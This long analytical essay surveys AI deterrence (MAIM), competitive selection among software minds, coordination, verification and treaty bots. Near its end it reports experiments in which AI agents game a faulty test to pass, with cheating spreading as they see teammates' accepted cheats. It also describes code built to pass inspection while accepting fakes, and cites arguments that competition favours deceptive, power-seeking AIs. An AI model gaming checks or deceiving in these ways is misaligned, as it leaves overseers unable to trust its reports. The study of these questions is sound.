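*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and warns that the first state to build one could dominate the others or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They might start by secretly interfering with the training of an AI model, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Governments that expect such sabotage have less reason to bid for dominance.

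Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest drawing a red line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They think the fleet would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. They also argue that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground and most AI developers have weak security.

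Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the analogy with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on preemption and not retaliation. They reply that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack anyway, and that warnings, inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make those attacks less likely to grow into a wider conflict. Their reply is reasonable, but because MAIM relies on preemption, the success of nuclear deterrence is poor evidence that it would work.

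Another objection is that sabotage may be too weak a penalty to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a state that tries still has a one in ten chance of dominance, while giving up offers none. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that sabotage would probably delay a project instead of stopping it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state determined to stop its rival might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which brings back the danger of general war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful without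 stopping every project, because a state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

States also need to know when a rival has made a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments could miss a real bid or mistake ordinary work for one. Counting chips and data centres would not reveal a better algorithm, and American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved strong results with comparatively little hardware. Even with good intelligence, many alarms would be false if real bids were rare. If a rival made a bid in one year out of 50, and spies detected 90 per cent of real bids but raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years, 73 per cent of alarms would be false.

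Critics also disagree with MAIM's supporters about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would have to rely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody gains much from attacking. Mazarr favours a similar policy, combined with promises not to attack other countries' AI projects.

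Whether resilience or a standing threat of sabotage is safer depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none of which would let one state dominate the rest. If so, resilience is safer. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are perhaps only months apart. But if AI can automate its own improvement, a lead of months could be decisive, and protecting every project from sabotage would also protect the one about to win. Hendrycks and colleagues would then be right that rivals would be tempted to attack, but they may be wrong that the attacks could be kept limited.

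### Whether "could" becomes "will"

Rivals that are able to destroy everyone may eventually do so, given enough time, because people don't forget how to make a weapon and they keep inventing new ones. If each new weapon carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction before defences caught up, humanity would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 of them.

But the conclusion follows only if the total risk has no limit, and nobody has shown this. Defences may improve, states may learn to handle crises better, and later inventions may be less dangerous than earlier ones.

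Compounding an average estimate of an uncertain yearly risk also understates the chance of long-term survival. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and stays constant, the average is about 0.5 per cent. Compounding that average over a thousand years gives a survival chance of 0.6 per cent. The correct answer is 45 per cent, because humanity would very probably survive in the low-risk case.

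A terrible war also doesn't necessarily kill everyone, so the risk of devastation is not the same as the risk of extinction. A war could meet Bostrom's definition of devastation many times over and still leave survivors, possibly with fewer weapons and less ability to make them. The survivors might rebuild both and face the same danger again.

Some people have looked for evidence in the fact that astronomers see no sign of other technological civilisations, which could be because all such civilisations destroy themselves. Nielsen (2023) opens a set of notes on Bostrom's hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which Carl Sagan called such despair "quite premature" and observed that humanity might instead be one of the first technological civilisations. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore weak evidence about what rivals on Earth will do.

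Finally, a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain only if rivals stay dangerous to each other for ever, and their rivalry may end in some other way first. If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent and the yearly chance that one power takes over is 0.9 per cent, the chance that extinction comes first is only 10 per cent.

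## How competition could become total

Rivals can change each other without ever going to war. If one gets ahead by giving up something it values, the others must give it up too or fall behind. After enough rounds of this, they may have little left except what helps them compete.

The process is a form of selection, which requires agents to differ, offspring to resemble their parents, and some kinds of agent to multiply faster than others. It is slow among humans because a generation takes decades and children only partly resemble their parents. A software mind could copy itself exactly within minutes. It could also redesign itself, so new variants would come from deliberate attempts at improvement as well as chance. Assadi suggests that uncontrolled competition would make such minds better at their jobs. They might focus better, commit more fully, and take more joy in work or be more afraid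 of doing it badly. They would lose features that didn't help, as whales lost their feet.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the first of two ways Bostrom describes that this could go wrong, the *mindless outsourcers*, uploads begin to trade parts of their minds. Once engineers can isolate the part of a mind that handles arithmetic or language and connect it to other minds, an upload no longer needs its own. It can hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it can hire an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes minds towards standard parts. An upload that keeps doing everything itself is less efficient than its rivals, and over time they outcompete it.

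The result might be an economy of modules and combinations of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to companies and states, which are complex and capable but which most people value only for what they do for human beings. Such a world could be enormously rich and have nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom objects to the loss of consciousness rather than to machines replacing biological humans, since a conscious machine could matter as much as a person.

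This scenario depends on whether parts of a mind can work well with parts they didn't develop alongside, which nobody yet knows. A language module might work well only with the executive module it developed with, in which case the most efficient unit could be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human brains evolved under limits that software doesn't share. For example, they can't copy one of their parts or send large amounts of data directly to another brain.

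In the second scenario, *all work and no fun*, minds stay conscious but do almost nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, dancing, friendship and art because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the most profitable activity might be endless repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argues that life's progress so far is poor evidence against either scenario, though he predicts neither. Even if life on 99.9 per cent of inhabited planets died out before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a history of unbroken progress.

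### Why incomes might fall to subsistence

People can afford to spend time on things other than survival because the economy has grown faster than the population. The economist Thomas Malthus expected instead that higher wages would let workers raise more children, who would then compete for work and drive wages back down. Bostrom thinks this outcome has been postponed because most people want fewer children than they could have and because human reproduction is slow.

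Low birth rates don't have to last. The Hutterites, a Christian group that opposes birth control, averaged about nine children per woman. If every child stayed in such a group while everyone else had two children per woman, a group that began as one person in a million would outnumber the rest of humanity within ten generations. In reality children leave and customs change, but a single group that manages to pass on its preference for large families could still outgrow everyone else.

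Software minds would also remove the second obstacle, since a copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. If their population doubled every month and the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level within a year. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

Settling space would only delay the problem. A civilisation that expands in all directions near the speed of light reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, but an unrestrained population grows exponentially. Suppose that stars are evenly spread and that the civilisation has reached everything within 100 light-years by year 100. By year 10,000 it has a million times as many stars. If its population has grown by 1 per cent a year since year 100, it has about 6 × 10⁴² times as many people. If the population has grown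 by only 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 20,000 times as large, so there are more stars per person than in year 100. But after around year 15,000, even this slower growth leaves fewer stars per person than in year 100.

Many minds might choose to make few copies of themselves, but those that make more will become the majority unless something stops them. Assadi therefore suggests that the modern era may be a short break between two long periods of subsistence.

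### What a small disadvantage does

Suppose two groups start out equal. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The second spends a little on what it enjoys and grows by 9.9 per cent.

| Years | Second group's size relative to the first | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

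Someone who watched for a century might conclude that the second group gives up almost nothing for its pleasures. If each round of growth took a week instead of a year, 10,000 rounds would take less than two centuries.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. The loser may run out of resources and die out, or it may keep everything it has but make up a shrinking share of the total. While both groups keep growing, as in this example, the second group loses only share. But no economy can grow by 10 per cent a year for thousands of years. If the total stayed fixed at 100 units and relative sizes changed as in the table, the second group's holdings would fall from 50 units to 29 after 1,000 years and to about 0.01 after 10,000.

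Bostrom would regard even a shrinking share as a disaster, because most of the world's resources would be wasted instead of supporting worthwhile lives. An agent with bounded aims might not mind. If 30 units satisfy it, 30 out of a million are as good as 30 out of 100, provided it can keep them, which is harder when everyone else has so much more. Under the contest function with decisiveness γ at 1, a side that commits 0.01 per cent of the total resources in a fight has about one chance in 10,000 of winning. Such a weak agent would need very strong defences, or laws that somebody else enforced.

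Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that property rights and markets would protect such agents. Richer and more efficient rivals might rob them openly, rob them by getting governments to pass favourable laws, or be first to claim whatever nobody yet owns.

Agents might also lose the values that set them apart. Suppose that in each generation one in 1,000 of those who value enjoyment stops valuing it, while one in 10,000 of the others starts. Even if both groups reproduced at the same rate, those who value enjoyment would eventually make up only about 9 per cent of the population.

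A million people might all want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, but they might all spend their money on something else because each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference.

### The race to settle space

In Hanson's model of space settlement, ships travel between "oases" such as stars, and colonists at each oasis build more ships. The fastest colonists eventually make up the leading edge.

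Their speed is extremely wasteful. If colonies at the edge usually produced more than one successful new colony each, some could travel faster by losing more ships, and pull ahead of the rest. Losses rise until, on average, only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found a new colony. For example, a colony might turn everything it has into a trillion ships, of which only one survives.

Durable ships become correspondingly valuable. Suppose a ship faces the same chance of destruction on each stretch of its journey, and one in a trillion arrives. If ships could travel twice as far at the same risk, one in a million would complete the journey, so colonists at the edge would give up a million ordinary ships for one with twice the range. Doubling the range again would raise the survival rate to one in a thousand.

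Colonists who fell behind but kept the same preferences would hurry to catch up rather than stay to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, where the trunks are resources that take too long to exploit to be useful in the race. Slower settlers with different preferences might use these resources later. Hanson says that neglecting such later waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis. Most of the settled volume lies far behind the edge, so the model is better evidence about who would lead the expansion than about who would end up with most of the universe.

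The result also depends on how many generations the race takes. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, so selection has many generations to act, while settlement by very long journeys involves few. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in steps of 10 light-years, but ten in steps of 100 million. A group whose relative size shrank by a thousandth each generation would keep 99 per cent of it after ten generations and practically none after 100 million.

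### Farming and the freedom of the present

The spread of farming is Assadi's main historical precedent for an evolutionary future. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Foragers who refused to farm could still lose their land to neighbours who farmed. Some foragers on remote islands, possibly including the Andaman Islanders, escaped this pressure because farmers did not yet have ships to reach them.

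Assadi describes two ways competition could determine the distant future. If technology eventually stopped improving, the most competitive practices at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what agents want. They might later gain full control over their future and use it to pursue goals that competition had given them.

Present-day life seems to be evidence against this. Countries keep many customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage, and they survive. Assadi's example is that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. But two unusual conditions may explain why these countries survive. Most people live far above subsistence, so societies can survive some inefficiency. Technology also changes so quickly that a practice seldom has time to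 spread everywhere before it stops being useful. Countries could therefore lose this leeway if incomes fell to subsistence or technology stabilized.

### Competing now and enjoying later

The main reply to this argument is that an agent can compete at full strength now and pursue its values later. Assadi credits the first version he knows of to Carl Shulman in 2012, and a fuller one to Paul Christiano in 2013. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. In the example above, the second group could also grow by 10 per cent a year and put off all enjoyment until the competition was over. The two groups would behave identically, so selection could not favour either.

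If this works, why hasn't it happened already? Christiano's answer, as Tomasik (2013) explains in *The Future of Darwinism*, is that evolved creatures mostly follow short-term drives. Those that like helping others help them straight away, while those that like power gather more of it, so the second kind soon takes over. Agents that planned backwards from distant goals would all see that they needed power first. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Investors who can wait longer, for example, tend to end up with more wealth.

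Shulman applied the idea to space. A ship that can build copies of itself has to carry an enormous amount of information, so an instruction to create happy societies after the race would add almost nothing to its weight. If the instruction slowed the ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Even this would matter over an unlimited distance, but the race has a limit because, as Assadi notes, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years.

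This is a good answer to the claim that values must disappear because acting on them uses resources. But it requires the race to end, or at least patient agents to reach a point where rivals can no longer take what they have. Suppose the second group waited 5,000 years and then began to enjoy itself while the first kept growing at full speed. By year 6,000 the second group would have fallen to 40 per cent of the first group's size, the same as in year 1,000 if it had never waited.

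Whether agents could ever safely stop competing depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. Nobody has good evidence about this. In a talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders will have the advantage (Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*).

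#### Whether values would last that long

Waiting is also pointless if the agent's goals change before the race is over. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could make values much more stable by preserving entire minds, which hold far more than writing does. Later generations could consult these minds about their choices. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that if a system's goals changed, someone might be able to restore an earlier version.

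Bostrom agrees that software could make copying errors extremely rare, but minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and combine in new ways, with effects that may be hard to predict. An agent could appoint an earlier copy of itself to review each change and reverse the bad ones, though the copy might struggle to understand a much more capable successor.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically certain to go wrong. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, they have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes and effectively no chance of surviving a billion. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are feasible for the learning systems that seem most likely to lead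 to AGI, and adds that competition may push AIs to improve themselves before they have checked that their goals will survive.

Checking takes resources that agents can save if they don't care what their successors want. If checking slowed the second group's growth by even a tenth of a percentage point, the group would fall behind as in the table, despite having given up every pleasure. The loss would hardly matter after 100 rounds but would be ruinous after 10,000. So whether the reply succeeds depends on how much keeping values stable slows growth and how many rounds the competition lasts, and nobody knows either.

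#### Whose values would survive

Tomasik accepts that patient altruists might keep their current influence but doubts that they would gain more. Companies, armed forces and rich families also plan strategically, and Tomasik does not see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future too. Tomasik therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value. Tomasik also thinks competition may remove much of today's altruism, because that altruism comes from emotions with no strategic use.

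This seems more plausible than Christiano's optimism about patience. If all strategic agents behave alike while they compete, selection would not favour kind ones over selfish ones. The values that survive would then depend largely on who had resources when the competition began.

#### Agents that want only to expand

Some values may also put agents at a disadvantage, no matter how patient those agents are. Carlsmith discusses the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. This assumption could fail against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

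Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Someone who wants galaxies for happy people and someone who wants them for paperclips would both rather keep the galaxy, so both would benefit from an agreement not to burn any. A locust has no reason to sign, because it doesn't care about anything that burns with the galaxy. Agreements can therefore prevent races that every participant regrets, but not a race that includes locusts.

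Carlsmith gives less extreme examples. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or profit from suffering, may have frail human beings to protect, or may stop to consider whether what they are doing is wrong, while their rivals can operate without these constraints.

Pure locusts may never exist, but competition could still make agents more like them, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake is less tempted to stop growing. Bostrom also thinks that at least some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Preventing new agents of this kind would therefore not be enough.

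### Could play and art survive as signals?

Some things that look useless can help an agent compete. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens can use it to judge a male's health. Human jokes, poems and parties may similarly show intelligence, wealth or good connections. If future agents needed to prove such qualities to each other, competition might preserve some of these activities.

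Bostrom calls this possible but gives reasons not to rely on it. Many animal displays exist to attract mates, and software minds may reproduce without mates. There may also be ways to prove a quality that use fewer resources. A bank already learns more from a borrower's financial statements than from an expensive watch, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly.

Even if costly displays survived, they might not be worth having, because a signal can be hard to fake, and therefore reliable, without being good. At potlatch ceremonies among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. This may prove a chief's riches as reliably as paying for music would, but it leaves nobody with anything to enjoy.

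### People in an economy run by AI

Dan Hendrycks applied the argument about selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition among companies and among armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Kulveit and colleagues described another process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people gradually lose influence without any AI seizing control.

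The argument starts from governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers, and companies' need for workers and customers. These needs give both a reason to treat people reasonably well, but that reason weakens as AI takes over more of the work. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't, so it faces pressure to stop waiting. A government that can collect most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep its citizens content. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, even if almost nobody would choose the result.

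Carlsmith agrees that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive for almost every job, but this doesn't by itself mean that human values will lose. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children still decide what the guard's work is for. AI systems might similarly earn money and provide protection on behalf of people who do no work.

For this to last, people must be able to get AI systems to pursue the right goals, and institutions must keep respecting the claims of owners who contribute nothing. The second condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Tomasik notes that almost every political institution that once seemed secure eventually collapsed, from the ancient Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union, and that groups with the power to redistribute wealth to themselves tend to do so. Carlsmith writes that human values could be at a competitive disadvantage even if engineers could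 give them to AI perfectly, and considers this the clearest statement of the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Would an evolutionary future be bad?

Competitive success doesn't make a result good. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that good. A world shaped by competition can still have value, since evolution produced human beings and their capacity for love and enjoyment.

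In *Earth A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that competition will continue and that evolution will change his descendants, including their values where necessary. Carlsmith is more worried but thinks the usual picture of a locust world may be too bleak. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can reason about itself is conscious, their world would contain much consciousness. It might also contain cooperation, which is often useful, and varied, changing ways of life.

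Kindness to those with nothing to offer is harder to defend on these grounds. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep cooperating because it benefits them, but is unsure whether concern for the powerless will continue. It is also uncertain whether pleasure would last. Assadi suggests that future workers might feel more joy in their work or more fear of failing at it, and competition would favour whichever feeling made them more productive.

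Stopping competition would not guarantee a better result. Tomasik is somewhat more hopeful about a future without it, but points out that whoever controlled such a future might still create suffering on a huge scale, for example by running detailed simulations of life in the wild.

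## Keeping limits without a ruler

A ruler could stop total competition by banning whatever gives rivals an edge. Assadi argues that separate powers might do so without one if they coordinated strongly enough to hold each other to limits, or if each were so easy to defend that it could ignore the others. An evolutionary future becomes likely if there is no world government and neither alternative works.

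### Assadi's inequality

Assadi sets this out as a chain of questions. Is there a world government? If not, is there strong multilateral coordination? If not, is there a strong defensive advantage? If the answer is no each time, he finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. That gives a lower bound on the probability of one:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

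If the three probabilities were, to invent some numbers, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, their product would be 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition continue.

Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and doesn't argue for any particular numbers. To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone would have to be 99 per cent sure of one of the conditions, or else give each of them about a 79 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that either assumption is false, the bound in the example falls to about 19 per cent.

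The inequality holds only if there is no fourth way for agents to keep their values. The obvious candidate is patience, meaning that agents compete at full strength now and enjoy themselves later. Patience is valuable because it gives Assadi's three conditions more time to appear, but it doesn't replace them. It works only if the competition ends, which would happen because one agent won, the rivals agreed to stop, or they could no longer reach each other. Those are roughly the same three conditions, which is why Assadi discusses patient agents under defensive advantage.

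Luck is a better candidate, because competition might happen to favour something people would have chosen anyway. For someone who gives this a 20 per cent chance when all three conditions fail, the bound falls from 21 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.8 × 21).

### The fishers of Alanya

In his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", Garrett Hardin assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had solved the problem themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have limited the use of common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water.

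Assadi's main example from Ostrom's work is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats in neighbouring spots did not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good and bad spots over the year. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

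This worked because a fisher who took somebody else's spot would probably meet its rightful user that same morning. The victim had a strong reason to object and could call on neighbours who relied on the same rule. The cheat could gain only one day's better catch, and he had to face the same people for years. Ostrom found similar features in other arrangements that lasted, such as clear boundaries, monitoring by the users or people answerable to them, and penalties that started small.

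Great powers have some of these advantages. They are few, they know each other well and they expect to keep dealing with each other. But they are slower to detect a breach, and a breach can win more. Suppose two powers each get 1 unit a year while both keep to a limit, and 0.5 a year after it collapses. A power that secretly breaks the limit gets 3 a year until the other finds out. If each power values a unit received next year at nine tenths of a unit received this year, and so on for later years, keeping the limit is worth 10 units.

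| Time before the other power finds out | Value of breaking the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 |
| 2 years | 9.75 |
| 3 years | 11.8 |

The limit holds if each side can count on catching the other within two years. But even if discovery takes only one year, the cheat might by then be too strong to punish, and so keep its 3 units a year for ever. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of this is more than 11 per cent. No fisher in Alanya could become too strong to punish by stealing a good spot, and the Turkish police could have intervened if one had tried to murder the rest.

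The best international precedents also involve little temptation to cheat. Countries successfully limited chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but a country that cheated would have gained cheaper refrigerants and no power over its neighbours. Assadi also cites the system that routes internet traffic, which coordinates a great many networks without a central authority that can force them to obey. But most network operators want the traffic to arrive. We can learn little from either case about limits on something that could decide who rules the world.

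Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted the same outcomes. In Assadi's example, a socialist and a conservative who each print political leaflets can't share a press run, but two socialists could, and would get more leaflets for their money. If most political disagreement is about facts, or if careful reflection leads people to the same moral views, future powers might have more in common than present ones. Assadi treats both as open questions. Similar values also wouldn't help if they made each party want something only one could have, as when two pretenders to a throne both care most about being king.

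### Proving things to a rival

Rivals often fail to reach a bargain because they can't reveal their strength safely. The United States, for example, would struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing information that would help an attacker. Assadi suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help.

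A standard illustration uses a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green one, which look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who sees colours can tell him every time whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. The man becomes sure that the balls differ in colour without learning which is red.

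Computers can already do this with mathematical statements. Statements about submarines are harder, because someone must also check that the numbers in the computer describe real submarines. Technology may also improve deception, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about whether verification or deception will improve faster.

### Making promises binding

Even with perfect information, rivals face the commitment problem, since nobody can force a sovereign state to keep its promises. One proposed remedy is a deposit held in escrow. Jon Hovi and colleagues suggested that countries joining a climate treaty pay large sums to a third party, which would withhold the money from any country that broke the terms. Assadi points out that a peace treaty could work the same way.

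The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If cheating is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed $20 billion. Even a large deposit may not deter an agent with bounded aims. The satiated agent in the earlier examples has 50 units and needs 30, so it could forfeit 20 without caring. No deposit would deter a power that expected to dominate the world, because it could take its money back after winning.

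Somebody also has to hold the money and decide whether a breach has occurred. Cryptographic escrow services can work without a trusted holder, though at present their typical customers are criminals, such as ransomware operators. Software can release a payment automatically, but it can't inspect physical evidence of a breach, such as the number of missiles a party has.

Bostrom and Shulman have proposed going further by having the parties jointly build machines to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls these machines "treaty bots". Each side would have to trust a machine that its enemy helped to design, and a programming competition shows how risky that is.

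The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on a scenario in which two states have agreed to dismantle warheads under inspection. A detector measures each object and compares it with a trusted reference. Because the measurements are secret, the software reports only whether the object is a warhead. Contestants had to write software that would behave properly in tests but later accept fakes, so that a state could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes of data went into the comparison, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass.

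### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that the winning trick might have failed in a programming language that supports *formal verification*. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most purposes. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its AI model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Treaty partners could therefore feasibly check much more than before.

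The proofs establish less than a reader might assume from the word "verified". One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and the input is below a set size. It doesn't show that their output is correct, and the Underhanded C programs could be dangerous without crashing.

The parties to a disarmament treaty would need to prove that "yes" means "this is a warhead", so they would first have to agree on exactly which measurements count as warhead-like. Heim warns that a deceptive partner could exploit misunderstandings about that definition. The proof also wouldn't rule out a doctored sensor, a compromised chip, or a different program installed after the inspectors left.

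### Agents that can read each other's code

AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't. Suppose two sides each decide whether to arm. If both hold back, they get 3 each, and if both arm, they get 1 each. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Ordinarily both arm, because arming is better for each side whatever the other does.

Suppose each side instead hands the decision to a program that can read the other side's program first. If both submit a program that chooses restraint when the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise, each side gets 3. A side that submits anything else faces an armed opponent and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and no outside enforcer is needed.

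Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one extra comma would start an arms race. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours a world with many AI systems over one with a single dominant system, points to work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that instead verify how the other will respond. It suggests that AI assistants with partly open code could help citizens and states commit to agreements, because the parties could test in advance whether everyone would follow through.

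Some writers expect advanced AIs to be so good at this that they would in effect act as one agent. If they are right, an evolutionary future is unlikely, although the result might count as a singleton. Assadi is not convinced. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from enormous tables of learned numbers. A future system may find its own numbers about as hard to read as people find their brains. Competition might reward systems that redesigned themselves to be readable, but they would still have to show that they were running the code they had disclosed. This last problem seems to me the hardest to solve, because it concerns physical machines and better mathematics won't remove it.

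### Defence as a way out

A community with a strong enough defence can keep a custom that reduces its wealth or power without needing anyone's agreement. Even if it falls behind its rivals, it can still exist in a thousand years.

The defensive advantage has to be very large, though, and it has to grow as the gap in arms widens. Suppose a community has a thousandth of its rival's arms and wants to keep the risk from an attack to 1 per cent. In the model of attack and defence used earlier, attacking must be about 99,000 times as hard as defending. If the community's arms fall to a millionth of its rival's, the figure rises to 99 million. Barriers that no amount of force can cross are therefore more useful than defences that only make attack harder.

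Distance has sometimes been such a barrier, as it was for the foragers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. They did nothing to create this protection, and it ended when other people built better ships. Some Andamanese still live much as their ancestors did, but they now depend on the restraint of India, a far stronger state, whose law forbids outsiders to approach them.

The expansion of the universe could one day separate groups of galaxies so completely that no ship could cross between them. A community that held a whole group by then would be permanently safe from communities in other groups. But gravity will keep each group together, so rivals within the same group could still reach each other. A community would also first have to keep its territory and its values for several times the present age of the Earth. Assadi also reports Lukas Finnveden's remark that the whole problem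 returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives an existing example from computer security, seL4. Each part of a system built on seL4 can access only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't get the rest. According to the essay, autonomous vehicles and other systems secured in this way withstood a challenge by DARPA, the American military research agency. A society of software minds might protect itself from rivals' code in the same way, but it would still need chips and electricity, which are exposed to more ordinary attacks.

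If anybody could make Bostrom's "easy nukes", even a community that no army could invade might die from the damage its neighbours did to the planet. Defences that prevent invasion would also keep outsiders from stopping a community that was building such weapons or mistreating its own members.

### Do AI agents keep to shared rules?

Most human limits depend more on norms than on proofs or barriers, and there is now some experimental evidence about norms among AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or give up and report the fault.

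Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. These are results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
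| An accepted cheat | 94% |

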